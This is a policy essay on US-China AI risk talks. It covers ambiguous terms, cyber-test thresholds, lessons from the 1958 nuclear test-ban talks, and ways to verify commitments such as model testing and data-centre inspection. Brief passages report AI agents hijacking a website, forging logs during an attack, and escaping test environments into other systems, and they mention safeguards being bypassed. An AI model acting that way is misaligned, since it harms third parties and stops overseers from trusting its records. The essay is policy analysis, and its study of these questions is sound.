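In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American is likely to take this to mean that the system will not hurt people and that somebody can switch it off. Kimmel points out that such words can also refer to protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats, as they have in disputes over cybersecurity. A model built entirely in China, on Chinese chips, could be "controllable" in this sense even if any user could trick it into planning a cyberattack. If both governments signed a statement calling for secure and controllable AI, one could respond by funding red teams and the other by replacing foreign suppliers.

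The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safe" or "secure", so a joint text about *anquan* testing might lead one delegation to prepare to discuss accidents and the other to discuss hacking. Replacing the general word with a specific event, such as a model giving usable instructions for making a pathogen, should avoid this.

A promise to keep "super intelligence" under human control would cover even a spam filter if the term is used in the Trump administration's broad sense, but no existing system if it is used in the researchers' sense.

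The term "loss of control" is not much clearer either. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the legal scholar Li Qiang writes that Chinese literature has no settled definition of the term for AI. Li proposes that it means either that the system does not operate as people intended or that people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The first part is very broad, and would cover a translation program that gets a sentence wrong. Li also quotes a passage of Framework 2.0 in which the phrase means the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A chatbot that gives a terrorist instructions for making such a weapon on request would count, although most American researchers would call this misuse because a person remained in control throughout.

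Li suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. Overall control means that the state organises, coordinates or plans the group's operations, as well as paying for or equipping it. Effective control requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the particular act. If an operator tells an AI agent to find weaknesses in a company's network, and the agent attacks a supplier without being told to, the operator might have had overall control of the agent but not effective control of the attack. "Human control" in the Lima statement could mean either, and the two would require very different command systems.

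At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, teams of unofficial experts from Brookings and Tsinghua exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). For an earlier set of military terms, the teams started from definitions their governments' agencies had published, as Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that the work was "about understanding why we define things differently". A diplomat who has read the glossaries will at least know which terms need more explanation.

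### A constructed example: a threshold of 45

Even with clear wording, the two governments could still dispute the numbers. In a hypothetical case, they have agreed that a model should be reviewed before release if it can complete 45 per cent of a certain type of cyber task. A tester gives a new model 100 such tasks, and it passes 40.

The model seems to be below the threshold, but 100 tasks are only a sample of what an attacker might try. If the tasks are a random sample and the results are independent, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 40 per cent, so it runs from about 30 to 50 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with a true pass rate of 37 or 48 per cent.

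A delegation that finds this too imprecise can ask for more tasks. If the model passed 160 out of 400, the interval would shrink to between 35.2 and 44.8, just under the threshold. That part of the dispute is about measurement, and more work can settle it. But with only 100 results available, the governments need a rule for borderline cases, and three reasonable rules give different answers:

- Review the model only if the whole interval is above 45. This model escapes.
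- Go by the score itself. This model also escapes.
- Review the model unless the whole interval is below 45. This model goes to review.

The choice depends on which mistake is worse. For someone who starts with no opinion about the model's true pass rate, these results imply about a 16 per cent chance that it is 45 or higher. If only the two possible mistakes matter, a review makes sense when missing a dangerous model is more than about five times (0.84 / 0.16) as bad as delaying a harmless one. More tests would refine the 16 per cent estimate, but no test can determine how bad a missed dangerous model is compared with a delay.

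The answer may also differ between models. A company can withdraw a closed model after discovering a problem, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A missed danger is therefore more harmful in open-weight models, which most Chinese developers release. A rule based on this difference in harm would be technically defensible, but Beijing would still see it as aimed at China.

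| Dispute about the example | Kind of dispute | What could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the model really pass 40 tasks? | Measurement | Checking the records or repeating the test |
| Would it pass more with better tools or several attempts? | Measurement | Testing it under those conditions |
| Do the tasks resemble real attacks? | Mostly measurement | Comparing them with known attacks |
| How much harm could a model that scores 45 cause? | Measurement, with a lot of uncertainty | Trials with and without the model; evidence from incidents |
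| What happens when the interval includes 45? | Political | A decision about which mistake is worse |
| Why 45 rather than 35 or 60? | Political, once experts have estimated the harm | A decision about how much risk to accept |

In a real negotiation, people may present one kind of dispute as the other. A delegation that expects its country's next model to score 47 has a reason to call the tasks unrealistic. The other delegation could ask what evidence would change its mind. The testers can then run any experiment it describes. If it can't describe one, the objection probably belongs with the political leads.

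### The case for each candidate

Scientists have a strong claim to define AI risk, because a definition is useless unless somebody can test a model against it, and the people who run the tests know best which results are meaningful. Scientists from the two countries have also shown they can agree on what to look for. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the red lines in the Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety included AI systems that copy themselves autonomously and systems that deceive regulators.

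But the premises are only about measurement, and defining the risk involves much more than that. A researcher who shows that a model copied itself in three of 50 trials has no special authority to say that a country should give the model up. Politicians might ignore the result if nobody makes them act. That is a good reason to publish it and to require a political leader to answer it in public, but it does not make the researcher the right person to decide.

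Political leaders have the best claim to decide which AI risks to accept. Accepting a risk usually means imposing it on people who never agreed to it, so the choice belongs to whoever answers for the country. Leaders also have to weigh the danger against economic growth and military strength, which are outside a tester's job. This argument applies even where leaders are not elected. Chinese voters did not choose Xi, but no scientist or company can accept a risk on China's behalf.

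The main objection is that leaders may not want a definition that works. Kimmel notes that both governments could have reasons to talk without acting, such as looking responsible or filling out a summit statement. Vague terms suit those purposes well. A leader who controlled the measurement could also choose one that the country's own models were sure to pass. Having someone else choose the measurement solves that problem, but it only partly solves the problem of leaders who don't want to act, because they could receive an excellent measurement and still refuse to set a threshold.

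Companies see new abilities before anyone else, and a test that was difficult in January may be too easy by summer. If the definition of AI risk has to be revised repeatedly, there is a case for having companies write it. American developers already do some of this work. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the developers' policies and technical reports called for evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

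Letting companies define AI risk creates an international problem as well as a conflict of interest. Another ChinaFile contributor argues that Silicon Valley holds "taxonomic power" over Chinese AI, meaning that Chinese developers adopt its terms and goals. The contributor writes that Chinese laboratories all began to pursue coding after Anthropic identified it as the key to AI that improves itself. An American company that defined a "dangerous" model would have even more influence over its Chinese competitors. Companies could reply that someone has to name new things and that nobody else is quick enough. Governments can still use the companies' data and ask them to propose tests without letting them choose the threshold for danger.

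The first argument for having security agencies define AI risk is that some of the work needs secrecy. A public list of the attacks a government fears most would help attackers, and a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to do badly on them. The agencies also know of weaknesses in government networks that no outside scientist has seen. These are good reasons to keep at least some test questions secret, as the American order does.

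They are weaker reasons for letting the agencies define the risk for both countries. China cannot agree to a threshold it is not allowed to see. Asia Society adds that a process built around cyber defence could miss biological misuse and models that act on their own, and that many people in the industry are uncomfortable with a classified test. Given the NSA's offensive role, Chinese officials would suspect that it wanted to keep the most useful abilities out of the definition. The agencies could answer that each country can run its own secret test. This would work if the two sides shared the scoring rules and an explanation of what a given score meant. Without that explanation, the two tests would not amount to a common definition.

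A joint panel of experts keeps one country's institutions from writing the rules for the other. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai states this concern most directly, writing that China would not accept a passive role in "frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". The argument is that whoever chooses the tests largely decides what counts as dangerous, and that Washington already uses security to justify restrictions that also hold back Chinese competitors. Chinese officials therefore cannot tell whether an American threshold is meant to prevent a biological threat or to block a competing product.

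China's state broadcaster, CCTV, took a harder line in a post published shortly before the September talks. Many observers read the post as a list of Chinese conditions. It called for distinguishing a "genuine security threat" from technological competition. It also called on Washington to investigate its own companies first, publish the rules it uses to identify dangerous models and allow outside audits. The Center for American Progress considers the demands about American companies mostly met, because several state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. But the rules for identifying dangerous models, which matter most for a shared definition, were still secret.

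An American could fairly object that Beijing drew up Framework 2.0 without asking Washington, but that supports Cai's call for reciprocity. A more serious objection is that a Chinese seat on a panel might become a Chinese veto. Testing of American models should not have to wait until both countries agree on the questions, so each government should keep its own domestic thresholds, and the panel's work should apply only to promises the two make to each other.

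Several proposals for such a panel already exist. Xiao wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly. Siddiqui and colleagues think official talks could reach an initial consensus on which dangers to test for and where the critical thresholds lie. The Center for American Progress proposes including companies and safety groups as well as officials and scientists. A panel could still produce only conclusions that nobody objects to, or its members could follow secret instructions from their governments. Publishing each side's reasons whenever members disagree would make both problems easier to see. Cai also wants poorer countries to have a say. A panel of two countries would not give them one, although it could publish its methods for them to use or criticise.

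### Geneva, 1958

The nuclear powers tried to separate technical work from political decisions in 1958, when they were considering a ban on nuclear tests. President Eisenhower proposed that experts first study whether anybody could detect secret explosions. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, initially refused because he considered a ban a political matter. Eisenhower then called such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Moscow took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while Washington meant that the experts would find out whether one was feasible (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

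The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account of the conference, describes how the Soviet scientists began with theoretical estimates of how far away a listening post could pick up the sound of an explosion in the air. Three Western scientists worked overnight on data from more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the distances were much shorter. The Soviet side accepted the correction with minor changes. The episode is good evidence that scientists from rival countries can settle a question of measurement when they have enough data.

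The experts had far less data on underground explosions, which only seismic waves could reveal from a distance. They had measurements from one such nuclear test, the 1.7-kiloton American Rainier explosion of 1957. To tell explosions from earthquakes, they relied on the first movement of the ground. An explosion should push the ground up at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should pull it down at some of them.

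The number of monitoring posts depended on the smallest explosion the system had to identify. To identify one-kiloton explosions, the Western scientists wanted about 650 posts and the Soviets proposed 100 to 110. For five kilotons, the Western figure was 160 to 170 and the Soviet figure was 130. The conference settled on five kilotons and the Western figure. The experts expected the system to identify 90 per cent of seismic events of that size, which would leave 20 to 100 unexplained events a year that might need an inspection.

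Seismology could show how many posts each threshold required, but choosing five kilotons was a political decision, which the delegates made inside a technical meeting. The Soviets also accepted 15 to 20 posts on their territory, foreign observers on some flights, and inspections in principle, all of which Scoville counts as political concessions. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, while the State Department sent three fairly junior observers. The experts did not settle who could order an inspection. Western governments wanted one after every suspicious event that nobody could identify, while Moscow wanted to decide case by case, with a veto.

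In January 1959, American negotiators brought new data from the Hardtack II underground tests in Nevada. They said the system would reach 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year could look like five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. Another American scientist, Albert Latter, calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by a factor of up to 300 by setting it off in a huge underground cavity.

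The Soviets refused to consider the Hardtack data because the instruments were not the ones specified in Geneva. Some of their later criticisms were better founded, since only two of the eight explosions had produced enough data to judge the system. An American panel proposed practical improvements. According to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, using about 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10 would make signals 1.5 to 2.5 times clearer against the background noise. But when experts from both sides met again late in 1959, they could not agree on a joint statement and attached three separate national views to their report.

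New data were a legitimate reason to reopen conclusions based on one explosion, but Romney's figures turned out to be much less accurate than those of 1958. By the early 1970s, seismologists had found that they could distinguish almost every earthquake in the Soviet Union and China from a five-kiloton explosion. By then the 1963 treaty had banned tests in the air, under water and in space. Doubts about seismology were an important reason it did not ban underground tests, alongside the unresolved dispute over inspections.

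The two sides did briefly agree on a threshold. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts believed was equivalent to about 20 kilotons, and in March the Soviet Union accepted. Seismologists later worked out how magnitude, *m*, relates to yield in kilotons, *Y*. Richards and Zavales give the relation as *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* for the Nevada site and *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* for the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Magnitude 4.75 therefore corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 in Kazakhstan, so the threshold would have let the United States test explosions about four times as large as the Soviet Union could.

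A shared score for AI models could have the same defect. If the cyber tasks were in English and used software common in American companies, a Chinese model might score 40 and still be as dangerous to Chinese networks as an American model that scored 50. Testers could check this by running both models on tasks from both countries. The political leaders who had chosen the threshold of 45 would then have to decide whether to change it. That would be easier if they had agreed beforehand on who could ask for it to be reconsidered and what evidence would be enough.

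## Who can check whether a commitment is kept

If the two governments agreed to review every model that scored 45 or more on a shared cyber test, each would still want to know whether the other was doing so. Government testers and joint technical teams could check some promises about AI if the other country lets them see a model or a data centre. Only governments can declare a breach and act on it. Outsiders may never see enough evidence to judge whether some promises are kept, including the one Biden and Xi made in Lima about nuclear weapons.

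### Four stages of checking

Checking a promise has four stages. Someone must collect evidence, which is called monitoring, then analyse it, decide whether the promise has been broken, and respond if it has. Verification means using the evidence to judge whether the promise has been kept. The table applies the four stages to a promise to test every frontier model for cyber abilities before release.

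| Stage | A typical question | Who can answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting evidence | Did the company run the test, and what did the model score? | The company, testers it lets in, whistleblowers, sometimes spies |
| Analysing it | Are the records genuine, and does a repeat test give the same score? | Technical experts, in or out of government |
| Judging compliance | Does a test of last month's version count? | The two governments, or a body they authorise |
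| Responding | Should the other side complain, suspend its own promise or impose sanctions? | Governments |

An engineer can show that a company tested an older version of its model. Whether that breaks the commitment depends on what the governments meant by "model", and the engineer has no authority to decide that.

A country that is breaking a rule may refuse inspection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that in nuclear non-proliferation other states can presume that a refusal hides a violation. An agreement on AI could also make the refusal itself a breach. Refusal would be much easier for the two governments to judge than the suspected violation, because both would know whether the inspectors got in.

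### Five promises and their evidence

| Commitment | Evidence that would exist | Who could reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People control nuclear use (2024) | Command software, launch procedures, records of exercises | Each country's own military; foreign spies, in fragments |
| Testing before release | Dated test records and the model itself | The company and any testers it admits; anyone can test the model if its weights are public |
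| Sharing incident reports | Logs at the company and at the victim | The company and the victim |
| No commercial cyber theft (2015) | Traces on the victim's network; the hackers' orders | The victim, for the traces; perhaps spies, for the orders |
| A limit on large training runs | Buildings, power use, chip sales, computer logs | Satellites, for large buildings; the operator, for the logs |

The nuclear promise is the hardest to check. A government could show a visitor the officer who has to approve a launch, but it would have to reveal the whole command system to prove that no machine can bypass that officer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" extent today, and to a "limited" extent after five years of serious effort. These ratings mainly concern mobile weapons, but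 the secrecy problem is at least as bad for nuclear command.

Verification matters much less for the Lima text than it would for a deal in which one country gave up a weapon in return for the other's commitment. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the text as two parallel declarations. The governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, and neither made its own restraint depend on the other's. A secret breach would be dangerous, but the other country would not have given up anything in exchange for the broken promise.

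If a developer promises to test a model before release, the released model is poor evidence of whether or when the test took place. If foreign testers download the model and find it dangerous, the developer may have skipped the test, run a bad one or ignored the result. The developer would need dated records to show which of these happened. It could also file a digital fingerprint of the model alongside the test results, so that anyone who later downloaded the weights could confirm that they matched the tested model.

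Incident reports are hard to check because a government may not notice when one is missing. Reuters revealed in September 2026 that a swarm of rogue OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, according to Chen. Until then, a government relying on reports could not have known whether there had been no incident or one had gone unreported. Even an honest company may have bad evidence, because agents can forge their logs, as those that attacked Hugging Face in July did.

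In the 2015 pledge, Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" online theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Kimmel considers the pledge unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge intent. Suppose hackers copy the design of a jet engine from an American manufacturer. The company's staff can find traces of the theft, and analysts may be able to link it to a Chinese government unit. But the unit could say it wanted to know how well the engine would perform in a fighter aircraft. The pledge did not forbid military espionage, and the traces would look the same whether the purpose was military or commercial.

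The hackers' orders might prove intent, as might delivery of the files to a Chinese competitor. An intelligence service that had such proof would hesitate to publish it, because Beijing could work out how the service got it. Negotiators can partly avoid this problem by banning an act that the victim can observe. The National Committee's delegates took this approach in 2025 when they proposed that neither country attack the other's AI data centres. Investigators would still have to identify the attacker, but they would not have to prove a motive.

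### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's main group of model testers, can examine many Chinese models without asking Beijing or the developer, because the developers publish the weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training. The centre began with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model yet, though behind the leading American ones. (Recent notices from NIST call the centre CAISSI.)

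The most detailed public comparison is of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) in five fields. CAISI committed to the nine benchmarks in advance, and two of them are not public. The results for five of the nine show how much the comparison depends on which benchmarks are chosen.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
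| Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Moving software to another programming language (not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics competition | 100% | 92% | 97% |

CAISI combined all the scores using a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>). On CAISI's rescaled measure of ability, DeepSeek's model scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28 points. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore more than ten times those of DeepSeek's model.

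CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, on the science questions, to rule out a mistake in how it ran the model. The dispute therefore seems to be mostly about which tests to use. DeepSeek may have chosen flattering benchmarks, or CAISI may have chosen tasks that suit American models. A Chinese institute could download the same weights and repeat the public tests, but not the software test that CAISI keeps private.

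CAISI also looked at safeguards, which are more relevant to misuse than a general score is. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished testing it on 8 July. The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. It appeared harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get round its safeguards, however strong.

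Another test, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser and asked it to build working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

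The testers also had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can complete the attack but not how often, because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders.

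These are good tests of what a model can do, and other laboratories could repeat much of the work. They do not show that a Chinese company has broken a promise, since none of these companies had promised Washington to stay below a given score. In the earlier table's terms, CAISI has collected and analysed evidence, but nobody has yet agreed to make a judgement from it.

### Shanghai AI Lab's tests

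China's best-known equivalent comes from the Shanghai AI Lab. In July 2025, the lab published a technical report on seven kinds of risk: cyberattack, biological and chemical misuse, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each risk, it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for danger it considered intolerable.

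No model in the report crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and the lab could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. The results are well over a year old, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable.

Singer reports Jack Clark as saying that the Shanghai lab's findings resembled Anthropic's. This is encouraging, but it is one person's general impression. The evidence would be more convincing if CAISI and the lab ran the same test on the same open-weight model and compared their scores.

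### Models that outsiders cannot test

Anyone can test a model whose weights are public. If a company sells access but keeps the weights, outsiders can still test the model by sending it questions, though the company sees what they ask and can block them or change the model. If the company withholds the model altogether, outsiders cannot test it.

How fully outsiders could test Kimi K3 depended on how Moonshot AI released it. The company launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The American and British testers published their assessment on 23 July and said that the way the company hosted the model had limited them to a selection of tests. Their overall cyber score rests on one benchmark, so it is less certain than the scores of other models. UK AISI planned to test the model on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were out.

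The strongest American models are much harder to get access to. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the US government still restricted Claude Mythos 5 to approved American users in July. They think that giving Chinese institutions access to such models is too politically toxic even to discuss. As a result, Washington can check the best public Chinese models, while Beijing has to rely on what American companies say about theirs. A Chinese official could reasonably say that if both countries promised to test their models, foreigners would in practice be able to check only China's.

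The American advantage may shrink. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed releasing its weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for such a delay. The delay is good practice, since nobody can recall published weights. But if Chinese companies start withholding their most dangerous models permanently, CAISI will be unable to examine the ones that matter most. It also cannot examine models that the Chinese military has never released.

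To get around this, each government could run the other's questions on its own companies' models and report the scores, but each would then have to trust the other's report. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, where a secret test could be run on a model without either owner seeing the other's material, but nobody has built one for this purpose.

### Inspecting 50 data centres

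A limit on large training runs raises a different problem, because inspectors have to check what thousands of chips have been used for. Suppose a country declares 50 data centres and lets foreign inspectors choose ten at random to visit, and that the inspectors always recognise a breach at a site they visit.

If one site is cheating, the chance of finding it is 10 in 50, or 20 per cent. If five are cheating, the chance that all ten visits miss them is

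(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.31,

so the inspectors have about a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95 per cent they would need to visit 22 sites. If only one site were cheating they would need 48 visits, which is nearly all of them.

Real inspectors also make mistakes. If they noticed a breach on only half of their visits to a cheating site, the chances of detection would fall from 20 to 10 per cent and from 69 to about 42 per cent. Repeating the inspections would raise the chances. Perfect inspectors who visited a new random selection of ten sites every year would have a 67 per cent chance of catching a single site that kept cheating within five years. That may be enough to deter a government that would suffer badly from exposure.

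If a country declares 50 sites but breaks its commitment at another site it never declared, inspectors could not find the breach by visiting declared sites. Even after visiting all 50, they would report no violation.

### Finding the fifty-first

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders could find hidden data centres. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size, so satellites can usually spot it. In one analysis of satellite images, a computer program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

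A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also use large, steady amounts of power.

Whether a small hidden site matters depends on the limit. The last two columns below assume that each chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100 in training.

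| Chips | Power | Can satellites find it? | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes, and it is difficult to conceal | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually, unless someone hides it | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unlikely | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 79 years | 290 days |

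A government that wanted to break a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level in Biden's old reporting rule, would need either a very large site or a long time. It could break a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in a month, in a building that nobody would notice. Koopmanschap and Barten found four detailed proposals with strict limits, which ranged from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>. They expect any limit to come down over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same dangerous ability with less computing. A developer might also split one training run between several small sites.

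Inspectors could also count chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That million is a very loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and it is ten times the figure in the top row of the table. New chips are easier to track because so few factories can make them.

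Deliberate concealment makes all these estimates less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site of even 100,000 chips, although they think one would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better than researchers who rely on public information. The paper does not cover how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

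### Which methods are ready

For large computing projects, Baker and colleagues say inspectors must confirm both that the declared work was what the operator said it was and that there was no undeclared work, in either known or hidden data centres. They propose six independent "layers" of checking, so that if one fails, another may still detect cheating.

| Layer | How it would work | State of readiness |
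| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they compute | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides trust read the data passing between chips | Engineers still have to develop the devices and the analysis |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Unsolved technical problems; also needs a trusted computer cluster |
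| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, but depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use, but hard to prove to anyone else |

The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade the three technical layers until research advances substantially. Whistleblowing may be ready to use but not equally available in both countries. An engineer in either country who reported a secret military project to a foreign inspector would risk prison.

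Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing types of agreement. They think governments could already verify an exchange of knowledge about AI risks, within political limits, but would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules on what happens inside data centres. Miles Brundage worked on both reports, so the two are not fully independent. Both date from July 2025, and neither government has since shown any sign of making the kind of effort they describe.

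*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that passes between a data centre's computers and the outside world, as raw evidence of how the operator used them. The paper does not cover undeclared sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as possible now, but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. The strictest kind of audit, in which inspectors arrive at short notice and take sample chips apart, is not yet feasible.

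Export controls may give some of these methods their first real trial. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers video inspections of data centres, which are relatively established, and new audits of how much computing a cloud company provides to each customer. The idea is to improve these tools by using them on chip exports, then use them later for an agreement on AI. But Beijing would be slow to trust an inspection method that Washington had developed to keep chips out of China.

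### Companies and their auditors

Washington's proposal that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" has advantages. Companies hold most of the evidence, and they can cut off a dangerous user at any hour without waiting for diplomats. Neither government would have to give the other access to its country's models. Companies have also admitted some failures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of a test environment and into other people's systems, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

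But a company that polices itself gathers the evidence, analyzes it and decides whether it broke the commitment, and a finding against itself would hurt it. The foreign government would see only what the company chose to share. Self-policing might work for incidents that leave an angry victim who can contradict the company. It is much weaker for a skipped test, which has no victim until something goes wrong.

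Under the White House accord that six American companies signed on 29 September 2026, each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The companies have since accepted deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They are to hire the auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees should "aim" to have met by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

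A good auditor could establish whether a company tested a model before release, which CAISI cannot learn from the released model. For an agreement with China, however, the findings would need to reach people outside the company, and the accord sends them to the company's own board. The accord also includes no Chinese company. CCTV called for outside audits in a post before the September talks, so Beijing might value them if it could see a summary and knew which standards the auditors had applied. Beijing would presumably have to offer audits of Chinese companies in return.

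### Governments and international inspectors

Intelligence services can collect evidence without permission and will do so whatever the two governments agree to. They are probably the only outsiders with any chance of learning about a secret military model. But their findings are hard to use in public, and the accused government can call them invented. Harack and colleagues think such one-sided methods can reveal the broad pattern of a country's investment in chips and electricity but cannot reliably show what the chips are computing.

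Government testers have better access to companies in their own country, although Asia Society found that Chinese testers work less closely with Chinese laboratories than CAISI does with American ones. Even if both countries' testers had equally good access, each government would be vouching for its own companies, and the other would have to decide how much to trust those assurances.

International inspectors would belong to neither side. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, visits sites and uses cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. For AI, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development. A network of such institutes has existed since November 2024, but MacCarthy and Schonander note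 that China is not a member. CAISI cannot stop a release in the United States, so it would also need new powers before it could stop one abroad.

A less ambitious body could leave governments to judge whether a commitment has been kept. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* says the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines AI verification as independently attesting to how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly. Experts could report only those facts. Beijing would probably like the UN connection more than Washington would, given Trump's hostility to international control of AI.

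A joint team from the two countries needs no new organisation. Each side brings its own experts and equipment, and both see the same evidence. The main drawback is that each side gets a close look at how the other works. The United States and the Soviet Union tried this on nuclear tests in 1988, two years after a group of private American scientists tried something similar without their government's involvement.

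### Kazakhstan, 1986

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the two countries' nuclear test sites. By July, American seismologists were recording ground movements at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet site, and two more stations in the region followed. Private scientists had placed monitoring equipment on Soviet soil within weeks, after Western governments had argued with Moscow about doing so since the 1950s.

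Measurements at the stations showed that the local rock carried high-frequency vibrations well and that there was little background noise, which suggested that nearby instruments could detect quite small explosions. The project also weakened the claim that the Soviet Union would never accept foreign monitors.

But the Soviet Union was not testing at the time, having declared a moratorium in August 1985. When it resumed testing in February 1987, it had the Americans switch off their instruments during explosions. The scientists had been able to collect evidence as long as the Soviet Union had no tests to hide. They had no treaty right to keep their instruments running, and the US government could not complain of a breach because it was not a party to their agreement.

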